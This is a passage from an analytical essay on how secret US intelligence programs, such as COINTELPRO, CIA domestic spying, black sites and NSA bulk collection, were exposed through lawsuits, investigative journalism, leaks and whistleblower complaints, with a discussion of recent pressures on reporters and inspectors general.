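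The answer came in January 2015, in a declaration by an official of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a police agency with a small intelligence arm. The DEA had used subpoenas, without court approval, to collect bulk records of Americans' calls to certain foreign countries, until it suspended the program in September 2013. *USA Today* reported in April 2015 that the collection had begun in 1992 and had at times covered more than 100 countries. If so, the program ran for about 21 years and stayed secret for about 23. The disclosure did not help Hassanshahi, because the court did not suppress the evidence.

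A criminal defendant learns of a secret program only if the government admits to some trace of it in his case. Investigators can avoid that admission by using secret information as a tip and then finding the same evidence again by ordinary means, a practice known as parallel construction. A program that never produces evidence for a trial is unlikely to be exposed through a prosecution.

### FOIA requests since 2025

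Much of what has changed recently for people seeking records from intelligence agencies is staffing and officials' priorities. In July 2025 Senator Dick Durbin wrote that the FBI had put about 1,000 employees on round-the-clock shifts to review files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. His office had received information that these employees included the section that answers FOIA requests. A law passed that November required the Justice Department to publish its Epstein files, and its reviewers were still working on them in 2026. Between July and the law's passage, a 43-day government shutdown interrupted FOIA work at many agencies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the intelligence agencies, announced in August 2025 that it would cut its staff by more than 40 percent.

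The administration has also released many records on its own initiative, including more than 230,000 pages on Martin Luther King Jr., one of COINTELPRO's targets. But officials chose the subjects, and most of the records were half a century old.

FOIA requests can still succeed quickly. In May 2025 the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an advocacy group, used one to obtain an intelligence assessment written the month before. In it, analysts contradicted the administration's claim that Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang in the United States. Reporters had already described the assessment, so the foundation knew what to ask for.

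### The need for a clue

Nearly all of these litigants had something to start from. Stern had a word, the ACLU had press reports, and Hassanshahi had a line in an affidavit. The activists in Philadelphia could see the agents following them. Customers who sued AT&T in 2006 over its help to the NSA had a newspaper story and a former technician's documents. FOIA requires requesters to describe the records they want, and a request for "any illegal programs" would fail. Litigation is therefore better at expanding a disclosure than at starting one. The DEA database comes closest to an exception, because no outsider had identified that program before the judge demanded an explanation.

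Courts may dismiss a lawsuit even when the plaintiff has some indication of abuse. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to NSA surveillance because the plaintiffs could not show that the surveillance had affected them or certainly would. The government can also invoke the state-secrets privilege to withhold evidence or end a case, as it did when Khaled el-Masri, a German whom the CIA had seized by mistake, sued over his detention.

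### Burglary as a crime

Stern's clue came from a burglary, and no government could make burglary an accepted check on its agencies. Police files contain the names of informers and of people who have done nothing wrong. A rule that excused the Media burglars because they suspected misconduct would also excuse Klansmen who broke in to learn who was informing on them. The burglars also did not know what they would find. If the cabinets had held only bank robbery files, few people would defend the burglary now. The historical record favors successful break-ins, because nobody commemorates activists who broke into an office and found nothing.

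The burglars replied that they had no lawful way to prove what they suspected. John Raines, a religion professor who took part with his wife Bonnie, made this defense in WHYY's *After exposing FBI’s agenda against left in ’71, burglars leave the shadows*, saying that citizens must step forward "when the ordinary business of government is not being done by government". The response to the first mailing supports him, since both members of Congress who received copies gave them to the FBI and Congress declined to investigate. The burglars also took some care over what they released, but they did not accept punishment for breaking the law, which some defenders of civil disobedience consider essential. The time limit for prosecuting them expired in 1976, and most of them stayed anonymous until Medsger published a book about the case in 2014.

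Their reply is a good defense of what they did in 1971, when Congress had no intelligence committees and FOIA was weak. It does not answer the objection to burglary as a policy, but they were not proposing one. The burglary would also be harder to repeat. The Media office kept its secrets on paper, in unlocked cabinets, behind a door that an amateur could force. "You couldn't trick the technology and get in the way you could then," Medsger told MuckRock.

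## Investigative journalism

Both reporters in the COINTELPRO story relied on government documents. Medsger had files that other people had stolen, and Stern had files that a judge had ordered the government to release. Most reporters who cover the intelligence agencies have neither. They talk to as many people as they can, compare the answers with public records, and infer what the program is. No single source has to know the whole program, and some talk because they want to defend it. William Colby, the CIA's director from 1973 to 1976, said in a 1988 interview that a typical source gave away "a little tiny piece of the jigsaw" without feeling he had said anything wrong, and that intelligence officers work in exactly the same way. The agency printed the interview in *Reflections of DCI Colby and Helms on the CIA's "Time of Troubles"*.

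Unlike a leak, an investigative story does not need an insider who sets out to expose the program. The two still overlap, because many investigations begin with someone who wanted a story published.

### Ramparts and the student association

The National Student Association represented student governments at about 300 American colleges. Its president reported in 1967 that it had taken more than $3.3 million from the CIA since 1952, according to The Harvard Crimson, and at one point the agency supplied 91 percent of its funds. The CIA wanted American students to compete with Soviet-backed student groups abroad. It also found the association useful for cover, recruiting and information, according to *The Secret Alliance*, a chapter of a once-secret CIA history. Among the association's staff, only a few officers knew about the money, and they had signed an oath not to reveal it.

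In March 1966 Philip Sherburne, then president of the National Student Association (NSA), broke his secrecy oath over lunch and told Michael Wood, the association's fundraiser, about the CIA's funding. According to the CIA's history, Wood had threatened to resign unless he got more responsibility, and Sherburne was explaining why he could not have full control of the fundraising. According to Joel Kramer's 1967 article *NSA's 15-Year Lie Was Finally Too Much*, Sherburne instead wanted to break with the CIA and needed Wood to find other money. Wood failed to find enough, could not explain the shortfall to the board, and lost his job. He then took the story to *Ramparts*, a left-wing magazine in San Francisco. Wood told Wallace Turner of the *New York Times*, in *C.I.A. Role Traced in Student Group*, that he had first tried to make Sherburne and others disclose it themselves.

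The story began as a leak, but Wood knew of the arrangement mainly from what Sherburne had told him, so *Ramparts* had to prove it by tracing the payments. The CIA had paid the association through foundations, which had to file public tax returns. In 1964 Representative Wright Patman, who was investigating foundations' tax exemptions, had named eight funds at a hearing as apparent CIA conduits, but he dropped the matter after meeting agency officials. The magazine hired researchers around the country, including three Harvard students, who found that one Boston foundation was passing the association as much as $80,000 a year. The trail led to a handful of foundations that the CIA's history describes as having "no visible means of support".

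By September 1966 the CIA knew that someone in the association had talked, and it tried and failed to find out who. *Time* reported that the agency later put heavy pressure on the association's officers to deny whatever the magazine printed. Eugene Groves, Sherburne's successor, refused. The association admitted the subsidy on 13 February 1967, and *Ramparts* advertised its article in two newspapers the next day. The State Department confirmed the story within hours. Nicholas Katzenbach, the acting secretary of state, had advised President Johnson to admit as little as possible, partly because he was not "absolutely confident that we are in possession of all of the facts" (*Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Katzenbach to President Johnson*).

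What legislators knew is harder to establish. A CIA list from 14 February 1967 names ten members of Congress, including Patman, whom the agency had briefed on the affair. The list does not date the briefings, so the CIA may only have been telephoning people as the story broke. Vice President Humphrey's office had probably heard something earlier, since Sherburne had asked people there for help finding private funds.

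The article gave other reporters a set of foundations to look up, and within a week they had used the same records to expose dozens of academic, labor and cultural organizations that had taken CIA money. Richard Helms, then the CIA's director, told a closed House hearing that the agency's hands were "totally clean". Johnson nevertheless appointed a panel under Katzenbach, and in March he accepted its recommendation to ban covert aid to American educational and voluntary organizations. The count lists journalism as the source of the public disclosure, with a note about Wood's tip and a lag of 15 years.

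### The family jewels

The CIA's two largest domestic spying programs continued into the 1970s, after its subsidy to the students had ended. In one of them, from 1953 to 1973, CIA officers in New York opened more than 215,000 letters between Americans and people in the Soviet Union, by the Church Committee's count. The program continued after the CIA's inspector general examined it in 1960 and 1969. Colby said in 1988 that he knew of nothing the program had ever produced.

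Operation CHAOS began in August 1967, when President Johnson wanted to know whether foreign governments were behind the movement against the Vietnam War. James Angleton's counterintelligence staff, whose main job was to catch foreign spies, ran it. The CIA's own studies in 1969 and 1970 found no evidence of foreign support, but the staff continued to collect names.

James Schlesinger, who became CIA director in February 1973, learned of such activities because of Watergate. Howard Hunt and James McCord, two of the men behind the 1972 burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters, were CIA veterans. In May 1973 Schlesinger discovered that McCord had written to the agency about the burglary, and that Schlesinger's subordinates had kept the letters in the general counsel's office without telling him. Colby, then his deputy for operations, remembered him shouting, "let's find out where these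 time bombs are".

On 9 May Schlesinger ordered employees to report anything, past or present, that might fall outside the CIA's charter. Colby drafted the order. The replies filled a 693-page loose-leaf binder, according to Thomas Blanton's *The CIA's Family Jewels* (2007), and people in the agency came to call them the "family jewels". Colby said the purpose was to "find this stuff out and keep it to ourselves", and then correct it. He wrote directives forbidding each practice.

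The armed services committee leaders who heard about the collection in 1973 told nobody else, but one of them, Representative Lucien Nedzi, asked why the CIA didn't publish it and "get the catharsis out of the way". Colby talked him out of the idea. Neither Colby nor Schlesinger told the White House. When Colby later asked why not, Schlesinger replied, "Oh hell, with that bunch of characters down there."

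### Hersh's article

Seymour Hersh of the *New York Times* had no single source like Michael Wood. According to Colby's reconstruction in the CIA's *DCI Briefing Concerning Domestic Activities* (1975), Hersh first heard about the antiwar program from former employees, then picked up hints from people who had contributed to the family jewels but had never seen the whole binder. He could then take each allegation to someone new, and officials who were horrified by it would tell him more while trying to correct him.

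In December 1974 Colby agreed to see Hersh, partly because Hersh had held back an earlier story at his request, about a secret attempt to raise a Soviet submarine. Hersh told him he had a bigger story than the My Lai massacre, which Hersh had exposed in 1969. Colby answered that there had been no massive operation, only a few things over 25 years that were "a little bit over the line". He meant to play down the story, but Hersh took the answer as confirmation.

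Hersh's *Huge C.I.A. Operation Reported in U.S. Against Antiwar Forces* ran on the front page on 22 December 1974. It described files on at least 10,000 Americans, informants inside antiwar groups and a unit that reported directly to Helms. It also mentioned "dozens of other illegal activities", including break-ins and the opening of mail. Hersh quoted junior CIA officials, former FBI men who felt the CIA had deceived them, and senior officials who confirmed the story's "basic accuracy" but warned against "unwarranted conclusions". He also listed what he could not learn, such as whether any president had authorized the spying.

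Nearly everything in the article was already in the CIA's files, and a few legislators had known about it for more than a year, but it was news to most of the government. A senior Justice Department official responded to Hersh's account with "Oh, my God". Colby briefed the department on 31 December, nine days after the story appeared, and gave President Ford a full briefing on 3 January.

Helms and Colby later disagreed about how much the article mattered. Colby thought Congress would have investigated anyway, because two senators were already proposing a select committee. Helms, who had less reason to flatter the press, thought Watergate alone would not have been enough. The Rockefeller Commission found in 1975 that the mail opening was illegal and that parts of CHAOS had exceeded the CIA's authority. The article appeared seven years after CHAOS began and 21 years after the mail opening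 began. The inspector general had discovered the mail program 14 years before Hersh's article, and someone else may have discovered it earlier.

### The secret prisons

On 2 November 2005 Dana Priest reported in the *Washington Post* that the CIA was holding important al-Qaeda prisoners at a Soviet-era compound in Eastern Europe. The compound was part of a network of secret prisons, known as black sites, that had at various times included sites in eight countries. She cited current and former intelligence officials and diplomats from three continents. The *Post* did not name the Eastern European countries, at the request of senior US officials.

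Outsiders supplied the names within days. The CIA moved prisoners in civilian aircraft, which attract less attention than military ones but leave more public records. American civilian planes have a registration number on the tail, and anyone can use it to look up the owner. In October 2001 a Pakistani newspaper had printed the number of a jet that took a prisoner out of Karachi. In 2004 Swedish television linked the same plane to the removal of two Egyptians from Stockholm. Its registered owner was a company whose officers seemed to exist only as names with post office boxes.

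Reporters and human rights researchers collected more tail numbers, and hobbyists who photograph planes at airports helped them work out where each plane had been. The reporters and researchers also obtained flight logs and compared the dates with former prisoners' accounts of when guards had put them on a plane. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, found that one of the planes had flown from Kabul to a small airfield in northeastern Poland in September 2003, then to Romania. The landings did not prove there were prisons nearby, but the records gave investigators from the Council of Europe, the continent's human rights organization, something to check. In 2007, the investigators concluded that both countries had hosted CIA prisons.

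The CIA and the White House already knew all this, and the agency's inspector general had been reviewing its interrogations since 2003. The CIA first briefed the leaders of the intelligence committees in September 2002, after it began using harsh methods. It did not brief the other members until 6 September 2006, the day President Bush publicly acknowledged the program, according to the Senate committee's later study. Most members of those committees therefore learned from Priest's article about prisons they had a legal duty to oversee.

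Soon after the article appeared, one host government demanded that the CIA close its site there, and the agency moved the prisoners out. A week after publication, CIA officers destroyed the interrogation tapes that the ACLU might otherwise have obtained through its lawsuit. President Obama ordered the CIA to close its remaining detention facilities in 2009, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled against Poland, Romania and Lithuania for hosting CIA prisons.

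The first black site opened in 2002, so the lag before exposure was about three years. The lag is shorter if one counts a December 2002 article in which Priest and Barton Gellman described secret CIA interrogation centers abroad, though that article did not reveal the network in Eastern Europe.

### Sources with motives

Critics of this channel point out that it depends on officials who have their own reasons for talking. Helms maintained that Colby was Hersh's source. The writer Edward Jay Epstein suggested that Colby had leaked the family jewels to get rid of Angleton. Colby denied it, though he admitted that he had been trying to edge Angleton out for a year and used the story to force him out.

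Even if Epstein was right, the files on Americans were real. A source's motive affects which abuses come out, and when, more than whether they happened. Reporters can also check one self-interested account against another. Hersh had sources among the CIA's rivals in the FBI and among the agency's own dissenters, and Colby's attempt to minimize the story supported its main point.

A reporter who needs officials' help every week may start to protect them, and that bias is hard to correct for. The Intercept (2014) published emails in which Ken Dilanian, who covered the CIA for the *Los Angeles Times*, promised the agency's press office favorable coverage and sent it whole drafts before publication. In at least one case, the CIA's reaction appears to have led to significant changes in the story. Respected papers also hold stories back when officials ask, as the *New York Times* did for more than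 a year with its 2005 report on warrantless wiretapping.

When one outlet has held back a story, another with less to lose has usually published it. *Ramparts* had no friends at the CIA, and the researchers who named Poland and Romania had made no agreement with the White House. But a country with only a few reporters on the subject, all dependent on official access, could not count on another outlet to do so.

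### Missed programs and wrong details

Journalism also misses programs that nobody mentions to reporters. Colby briefed the Justice Department on a list of 18 items. Hersh's article didn't mention two of the worst, the drug tests on unwitting people and the plots to kill foreign leaders. No reporter found the DEA's database of phone records before a judge demanded an explanation of it. This objection has no good answer, except that a reporter can start from a rumor too weak to support a lawsuit.

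Colby complained to his staff that Hersh had joined "two or three totally disconnected elements" to create a massive operation. The complaint was partly unfair, because the article put the older break-ins and mail opening in a separate category from the antiwar spying. Its figure of 10,000 files was also close to the 9,900 on Colby's own list. The Rockefeller Commission later counted files on only 7,200 citizens, but it also found a computer index with more than 300,000 names.

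Some of the errors understated the CIA's abuses. Hersh's sources told him that the older operations were aimed at suspected foreign agents, but the CIA had read ordinary people's letters through its mail program until 1973. Priest wrote that more than 100 prisoners had passed through the covert system, a count that included those the CIA handed to other governments. The Senate committee later counted at least 119 in the CIA's own custody.

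Stories that rest on one person deserve more suspicion. A week after his first article, Hersh published *Underground for the C.I.A. in New York*, a former agent's account of spying on students. Colby said he could make no sense of it and had told Hersh so. The prose in *Ramparts* was overheated, but Time's *The Silent Service* judged the *Ramparts* article on the students "essentially accurate".

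Hersh also owed more to the CIA's internal review than people usually recognize. Colby said Hersh could not have written the article without the 1973 collection, which had brought together scattered misdeeds and got employees talking about them. If so, exposure took both an internal inquiry to find the material and a reporter to publish it, because the CIA had meant to keep the results to itself.

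### Pressure on reporters since 2025

Reporters who rely on confidential sources have less legal protection than they had in 2024. In April 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi withdrew a Biden administration policy that had, with narrow exceptions, stopped prosecutors from seizing reporters' records or forcing them to testify about their sources. The new policy allows both, but still calls for senior approval and narrowly drawn demands.

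On 14 January 2026 FBI agents searched the Virginia home of Hannah Natanson, a *Washington Post* reporter, and took her phone, two laptops and a watch. They were investigating a government contractor accused of keeping classified documents, and told her she was not a target. Natanson had written a few weeks earlier that more than 1,000 current and former federal employees had contacted her. A search like this can therefore identify many people who have nothing to do with the case, including some who shared only a harmless piece of information. In February a magistrate judge criticized prosecutors for failing to mention in their warrant application a 1980 law that restricts searches of journalists. He ruled that the court, not the government, would examine the devices.

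The Defense Department has also restricted access to the Pentagon. Rules it issued in autumn 2025 let officials treat reporters as security risks and take away their building passes for soliciting unauthorized information from employees. Nearly all the major news organizations, including Fox News, gave up their passes in October rather than sign the rules. The *New York Times* sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge ruled central parts of the policy unconstitutional. The department responded by closing the press offices inside the building and requiring visiting reporters to have an escort, in front of whom an officer is unlikely to mention doubts about a program.

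## Leaks and whistleblowing by insiders

Michael Wood had heard about the CIA's student subsidies over lunch, so *Ramparts* had to prove his story from tax returns. An insider who provides documents can spare reporters that work. Insiders can also complain to an official legally authorized to hear the complaint instead of going to reporters.

A leak is an insider's unauthorized disclosure of confidential information, usually to a reporter. Many leaks expose no wrongdoing. *Leaking and Legitimacy* (Kwoka, 2015) repeats a Brookings Institution researcher's list of motives for leaking, including self-importance, revenge, winning a reporter's favor and testing how people will react to a plan. Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler introduced the term "accountability leak" in *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers* (2014) for an unauthorized disclosure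 intended to expose systemic wrongdoing or error.

Protected whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing through a channel the law authorizes, such as an inspector general. Agencies cannot legally punish an employee for it. An accountability leaker can go to prison, even if he has the same facts and motive as a protected whistleblower.

### Army surveillance of civilians

In the late 1960s Christopher Pyle, an Army captain, taught law at the Army's intelligence school in Baltimore. At a briefing he learned that soldiers in plain clothes were watching political protests across the country and keeping files on the people involved. He left the Army and described the system in the *Washington Monthly* in January 1970. He wrote that nearly 1,000 investigators were working from some 300 offices. He then persuaded more than 100 former agents to tell Congress, the courts and the press what they knew.

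Pyle was not prosecuted, and Senator Sam Ervin's subcommittee on constitutional rights hired him to help with its investigation. The Army cut back the surveillance, which the Church Committee later judged improper.

Benkler treats Pyle as an easy case of an accountability leaker. Pyle fits the category a little loosely, since he had already left the Army, wrote under his own name and testified to Congress lawfully. The count still lists his disclosure as a leak, because an insider supplied the account himself and no reporter had to assemble it. Pyle also has the best claim to having first discovered the surveillance, as he had no part in running it. By his account, it had gone on for about four years.

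### Two complaints through the legal channel

In 1970 Pyle had no intelligence committee or independent inspector general to turn to, but a CIA officer who objected to President Trump's dealings with Ukraine in 2019 had both. On 12 August he filed a complaint with Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community. He wrote that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president in a phone call to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. He also wrote that White House officials had moved the record of the call to a computer system meant for the most sensitive secrets.

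Atkinson found the complaint credible and ruled that it was an "urgent concern", the legal category for complaints entitled to go to the intelligence committees. Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, then had seven days to forward it. Instead, he consulted lawyers at the White House and the Justice Department. The Justice Department's lawyers advised that the law did not require him to forward it, because the president's conduct was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority.

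On 9 September Atkinson told the committees that a complaint existed, without revealing its subject. Adam Schiff, the Democrat who chaired the House committee, made the dispute public four days later. Reporters soon found out what the complaint was about, and the administration gave it to Congress on 25 September, about six weeks after the officer filed it. The House impeached Trump in December, the Senate acquitted him, and in April 2020 he dismissed Atkinson.

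The affair does not count as an abuse here because the conduct was the president's, not an intelligence agency's. It was a mixed result for the channel, since the complaint reached Congress only after an inspector general bypassed his director and a chairman from the other party went to the press.

A complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, who became director of national intelligence in 2025, took more than eight months to reach Congress. An intelligence employee filed it on 21 May 2025, alleging that officials had restricted a highly classified report for political reasons and that an agency's lawyers had failed to report a possible crime. The report was about an intercepted call in which two foreigners discussed someone close to Trump, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. The employee's lawyer said Gabbard had taken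 a paper copy to the White House chief of staff and stopped the NSA from distributing the report normally.

The acting inspector general, Tamara Johnson, decided that the complaint would be an urgent concern if true. She then found the first allegation not credible and could not assess the second. The employee could still go to the committees, but Gabbard's office had to provide the required security instructions. The inspector general's office asked for them at least monthly from June, according to *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026). Gabbard said in December that she had not known about the problem.

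Congressional leaders finally saw a copy in the first days of February 2026, just as the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that the complaint existed. The article may not have forced the release, since Gabbard had given her final approval on 30 January, according to CBS News' *Intelligence watchdog shares whistleblower complaint involving Gabbard with Congress after monthslong delay*. But the *Journal* may already have been asking questions by then.

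The complaint may well have been weak. Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, a former Gabbard aide, wrote that he would probably not have called it urgent, and the Republican chairman of the House committee agreed that it was not credible. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said the copy was too heavily redacted for him to judge. But a strong complaint would also have had to pass through the office of the official it accused.

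Future complainants may also find less independent people to hear them. Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general across the government by June 2026, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Who watches the watchdogs?*

According to a 2021 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, reporting to an inspector general works better for employees who have seen an isolated abuse than for those who think an official policy is illegal or that the overseers themselves have failed. The NSA's surveillance after 2001 was a policy that the president had approved.

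### Who knew about the NSA program

In October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President Bush authorized the NSA to intercept some calls and emails between the United States and other countries without warrants. The NSA also began collecting records of Americans' calls and emails in bulk. The 1978 surveillance law required a court order for much of this.

The White House controlled who could read the legal justification for the program. The Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, normally has several lawyers review important advice. The White House cleared only one of them, John Yoo, to know about the program, so none of his colleagues could check his reasoning. When the NSA's general counsel asked to see Yoo's opinion, the vice president's lawyer refused, but read him a few paragraphs over the telephone.

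Outside the executive branch, the White House told the chairman and senior minority member of each congressional intelligence committee about the NSA's warrantless surveillance program on 25 October 2001. It later told the presiding judge of the surveillance court, but the other judges did not officially learn of the program until 2006. After a briefing in July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote by hand to Vice President Cheney that he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities" because he could not consult his staff or a lawyer. He kept a copy of the letter in a safe.

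Under the counting rule, congressional overseers made the first discovery, because the White House told them about the surveillance in October 2001. They took no visible action. Benkler counts their silence as failed oversight, since officials later had to change the law to continue the surveillance. It is hard to know what the legislators understood. Attorney General Alberto Gonzales later said none of those briefed in March 2004 had objected, but Nancy Pelosi, who attended, said she had.

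### The revolt inside the Justice Department

Yoo left in 2003. Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, read Yoo's opinions and concluded that the department could not defend parts of the program. In March 2004, while Attorney General John Ashcroft was in intensive care, his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify in his place that the program was legal. Gonzales, then the White House counsel, and Andrew Card, the chief of staff, went to Ashcroft's hospital bed to get his signature, but Ashcroft also refused.

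Bush renewed the program the next day without the department's approval. Comey, the FBI director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign, and Bush then agreed to changes. The NSA stopped collecting email records in bulk until the surveillance court approved the collection that July.

The revolt is the best evidence in this case that insiders can correct a program without telling the public. But the correction took more than two years and a change of personnel, and warrantless interception of calls continued. The other surveillance judges and most of Congress did not hear about the dispute.

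### Thomas Tamm and the New York Times

Thomas Tamm worked in the Justice Department office that prepared applications to the surveillance court. He noticed that some cases went only to the presiding judge and that colleagues would not discuss what they called "the program". By his account, a supervisor told him she assumed it was illegal. He approached a former colleague on the Senate Judiciary Committee staff, who would not talk about it. In the spring of 2004 he called Eric Lichtblau of the *New York Times* from a pay phone in a Washington subway station.

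Tamm had never been given access to the surveillance program and could not explain how it worked. Lichtblau and his colleague James Risen had other sources, and their article cited nearly a dozen current and former officials. The count therefore lists journalism as the channel of disclosure, with a note about Tamm.

The reporters had a draft by autumn 2004, before the presidential election. Officials told Bill Keller, the paper's editor, that publication would help terrorists and that government lawyers agreed the program was legal. Keller held the story. Over the next year his reporters learned how bitterly some of those lawyers had objected, which undercut the assurance he had relied on. Risen was also about to publish the material in a book. In December 2005 Bush asked the paper's publisher and editors in person not to run the story, but they ran it on 16 December.

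The public learned of the program four years after it began, and would have learned after three if Keller had not waited. Days later James Robertson, one of the surveillance court judges whom the White House had not told about the program, resigned from the court. A federal judge ruled the program illegal in August 2006, but an appeals court threw out the case because the plaintiffs could not prove that the NSA had listened to them. In January 2007 the administration put the interceptions under the surveillance court's authority, and Congress then rewrote the law. Benkler says causation is hard to prove here, but thinks the timing strongly suggests that exposure played a large part in these changes. The 2004 revolt had led to smaller changes much more quickly.

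FBI agents searched Tamm's house in 2007. The Justice Department dropped the investigation in 2011 without charging him.

### The room at AT&T

Mark Klein, an AT&T technician in San Francisco, discovered in 2003 that his company had installed equipment that copied Internet traffic and sent the copy to a locked room that only NSA-cleared technicians could enter. Klein kept some of the wiring documents when he retired. After the *Times* article, he understood what they might mean and took them to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that was preparing to sue AT&T.

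The *Los Angeles Times* had the documents early and did not publish. Its editor had spoken to intelligence officials, though he denied that they influenced him. The *New York Times* reported Klein's account in April 2006.

Klein had no security clearance and his documents were not classified, so the word "leaker" fits him only loosely. Officials could not have stopped him by keeping him off an access list, because he had never needed to be on one. A secret program that depends on a private company's equipment creates witnesses like him. Klein helped with a lawsuit, which ended after Congress gave the telephone companies immunity in 2008.

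### The NSA staff who complained about waste

Three NSA veterans, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Ed Loomis, used the legal channel. In September 2002 they and Diane Roark, who had overseen the NSA as a House intelligence committee staffer, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about Trailblazer, a data-analysis system on which the NSA was spending heavily. They argued that ThinThread, which Binney had helped develop inside the agency, was far cheaper and protected Americans' privacy better. Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, became one of the inspector general's main sources.

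The inspectors general of the NSA and the Defense Department eventually agreed that Trailblazer was an expensive failure. But the complaint was about a wasteful contract, and the investigation did not examine the warrantless surveillance. Roark had separately raised her doubts about the surveillance with people on the House committee, without success.

In July 2007 FBI agents looking for the source of the *Times* article raided the homes of all four complainants, none of whom had spoken to the paper. By then Drake had given up on complaining internally and had talked to a *Baltimore Sun* reporter about waste at the NSA. He said he gave her nothing classified. In 2010 prosecutors indicted him on ten counts, five of them under the Espionage Act, the 1917 law the government uses against leakers. In June 2011, days before his trial, prosecutors dropped the charges in return for a guilty plea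 to misusing a government computer, a misdemeanor.

### Bulk phone records and Edward Snowden

The NSA went on collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and from May 2006 it had the surveillance court's approval. These records show who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. The government relied on a section of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, that let it obtain business records relevant to an investigation. Officials reasoned that everyone's calls could be relevant, and kept that interpretation secret.

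Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, two Democrats on the Senate intelligence committee, knew about the interpretation and objected, but secrecy rules let them say only that something was wrong. In May 2011 Wyden told the Senate that when Americans learned how the government had interpreted the law, "they will be stunned and they will be angry". Few people outside Congress could tell what he meant. At an open hearing in March 2013, he asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans, and Clapper answered, "No, sir."

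Senators Wyden and Udall could have disclosed more, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in debate. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel used that protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record. But Wyden and Udall would have risked losing their committee seats and their access to later secrets.

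Most other members of Congress could at least have learned about the collection. Before votes to renew the law, the administration offered them classified briefings on it in secure rooms. They could not take notes there and usually had no staff with the right clearances. Benkler calls this "oversight theater".

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor in Hawaii, copied a very large number of the agency's files and gave them to three journalists, Glenn Greenwald, Laura Poitras and Barton Gellman. On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published a surveillance court order that required Verizon to hand over its customers' call records daily. Unlike Tamm's hints, the order revealed the program by itself, so this case is counted as a leak. Snowden later said Drake's treatment had helped persuade him not to rely on internal complaints. Contractors such as Snowden also had weaker protection against retaliation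 than agency staff until Congress corrected this in 2018.

The official response was quick by the standards of earlier cases:

- Members of Congress introduced 19 bills within six months.
- The ACLU, a Verizon customer, could now show that the NSA had its records, and it sued. An appeals court ruled in 2015 that the Patriot Act had never authorized the program.
- Congress ended the bulk collection that June. It also let the surveillance court hear from outside lawyers and required officials to release the court's important opinions.
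- The Justice Department began telling some criminal defendants that evidence against them came from NSA surveillance, as the law already required.

Officials had credited NSA surveillance with helping to stop 54 terrorist plots. Under questioning in the Senate, they could name at most one case in which the phone records had been essential. It involved a Somali immigrant who had sent $8,500 to the militant group al-Shabaab.

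The surveillance court had supervised the phone records program for seven years and found repeated violations of its rules, but it apparently wrote nothing about whether the program was constitutional until August 2013. Benkler concludes that public disclosure, "and nothing else", was at the root of the reforms. That conclusion is persuasive for the phone records, because judges and legislators had known about the collection for years and kept renewing it.

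The lag before disclosure is almost twelve years counting from October 2001, or less than five if a *USA Today* article of May 2006 counts as the disclosure. The newspaper described a vast NSA database of domestic call records, but two of the companies it named denied taking part, and it later admitted that it could not confirm their role. The court order later confirmed that the NSA was collecting domestic call records.

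### How many leaks expose wrongdoing

To show that accountability leaks follow a pattern and are not isolated cases, Benkler reviewed 22 people who had leaked or blown the whistle on national security matters since the Second World War. Sixteen of them did so between 2002 and 2013, and he judged that "twelve to fourteen" of the sixteen had acted over systemic failures. He attributes the cluster to a crisis of conscience inside the government over torture, detention and spying. He thinks technology explains much less, since only Snowden and Chelsea Manning, an Army analyst, needed computers to do what they did.

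His footnote names eleven clear cases and two doubtful ones, so the range should be eleven to thirteen. Of the eleven, only Tamm, Manning, Snowden and Russ Tice, another source for the *Times*, disclosed secrets to the press without permission in order to expose a systemic wrong. Five of the others are the NSA staff and Roark, who were all involved in the same dispute, and four of those five gave the press nothing. The other two are Klein, whose documents were not classified, and Jesselyn Radack, a Justice Department lawyer whose emails were not classified either.

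Benkler chose some cases because they were whistleblowing or accountability leaks, and the rest because prosecutors had brought charges. Routine leaks by senior officials rarely lead to charges, so his list includes few of them. The list shows that accountability leaks recur in periods of crisis, but not what share of all leaks they make up.

### What happens to the insiders

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers a broader sample of 30 whistleblowers, drawn at random from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020. The cases span fifteen industries, and a fifth of them were in intelligence.

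Half of the 30 insiders first reported the problem inside their organization. By their last report, at least 83 percent had gone to someone outside it. Between 57 and 67 percent faced retaliation, a range that allows for cases with incomplete records, and about half suffered harm to their careers. At least a third appeared to have a grudge, although at least 87 percent had a moral motive.

The sample contains only famous, successful cases, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. Employees whose managers listen and fix the problem seldom become well known, so the sample probably exaggerates how often people end up going outside their organization. It also omits people who complained, failed and gave up. However, the shift from internal to external reporting matches earlier research on less prominent whistleblowers, and it describes Drake and Tamm well.

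The main danger for leakers of classified information is prosecution. In the twentieth century the government convicted only one person under the Espionage Act for giving information to the press, Samuel Morison, who sent satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier to a defense magazine. The Obama administration prosecuted more leakers than all its predecessors combined. Manning received 35 years for giving hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic records to WikiLeaks, and served about seven before Obama commuted her sentence. The courts do not let a defendant argue that the public needed to know. Benkler wants Congress to create such a defense for people who reasonably believe they are exposing serious wrongdoing and take care to limit the harm.

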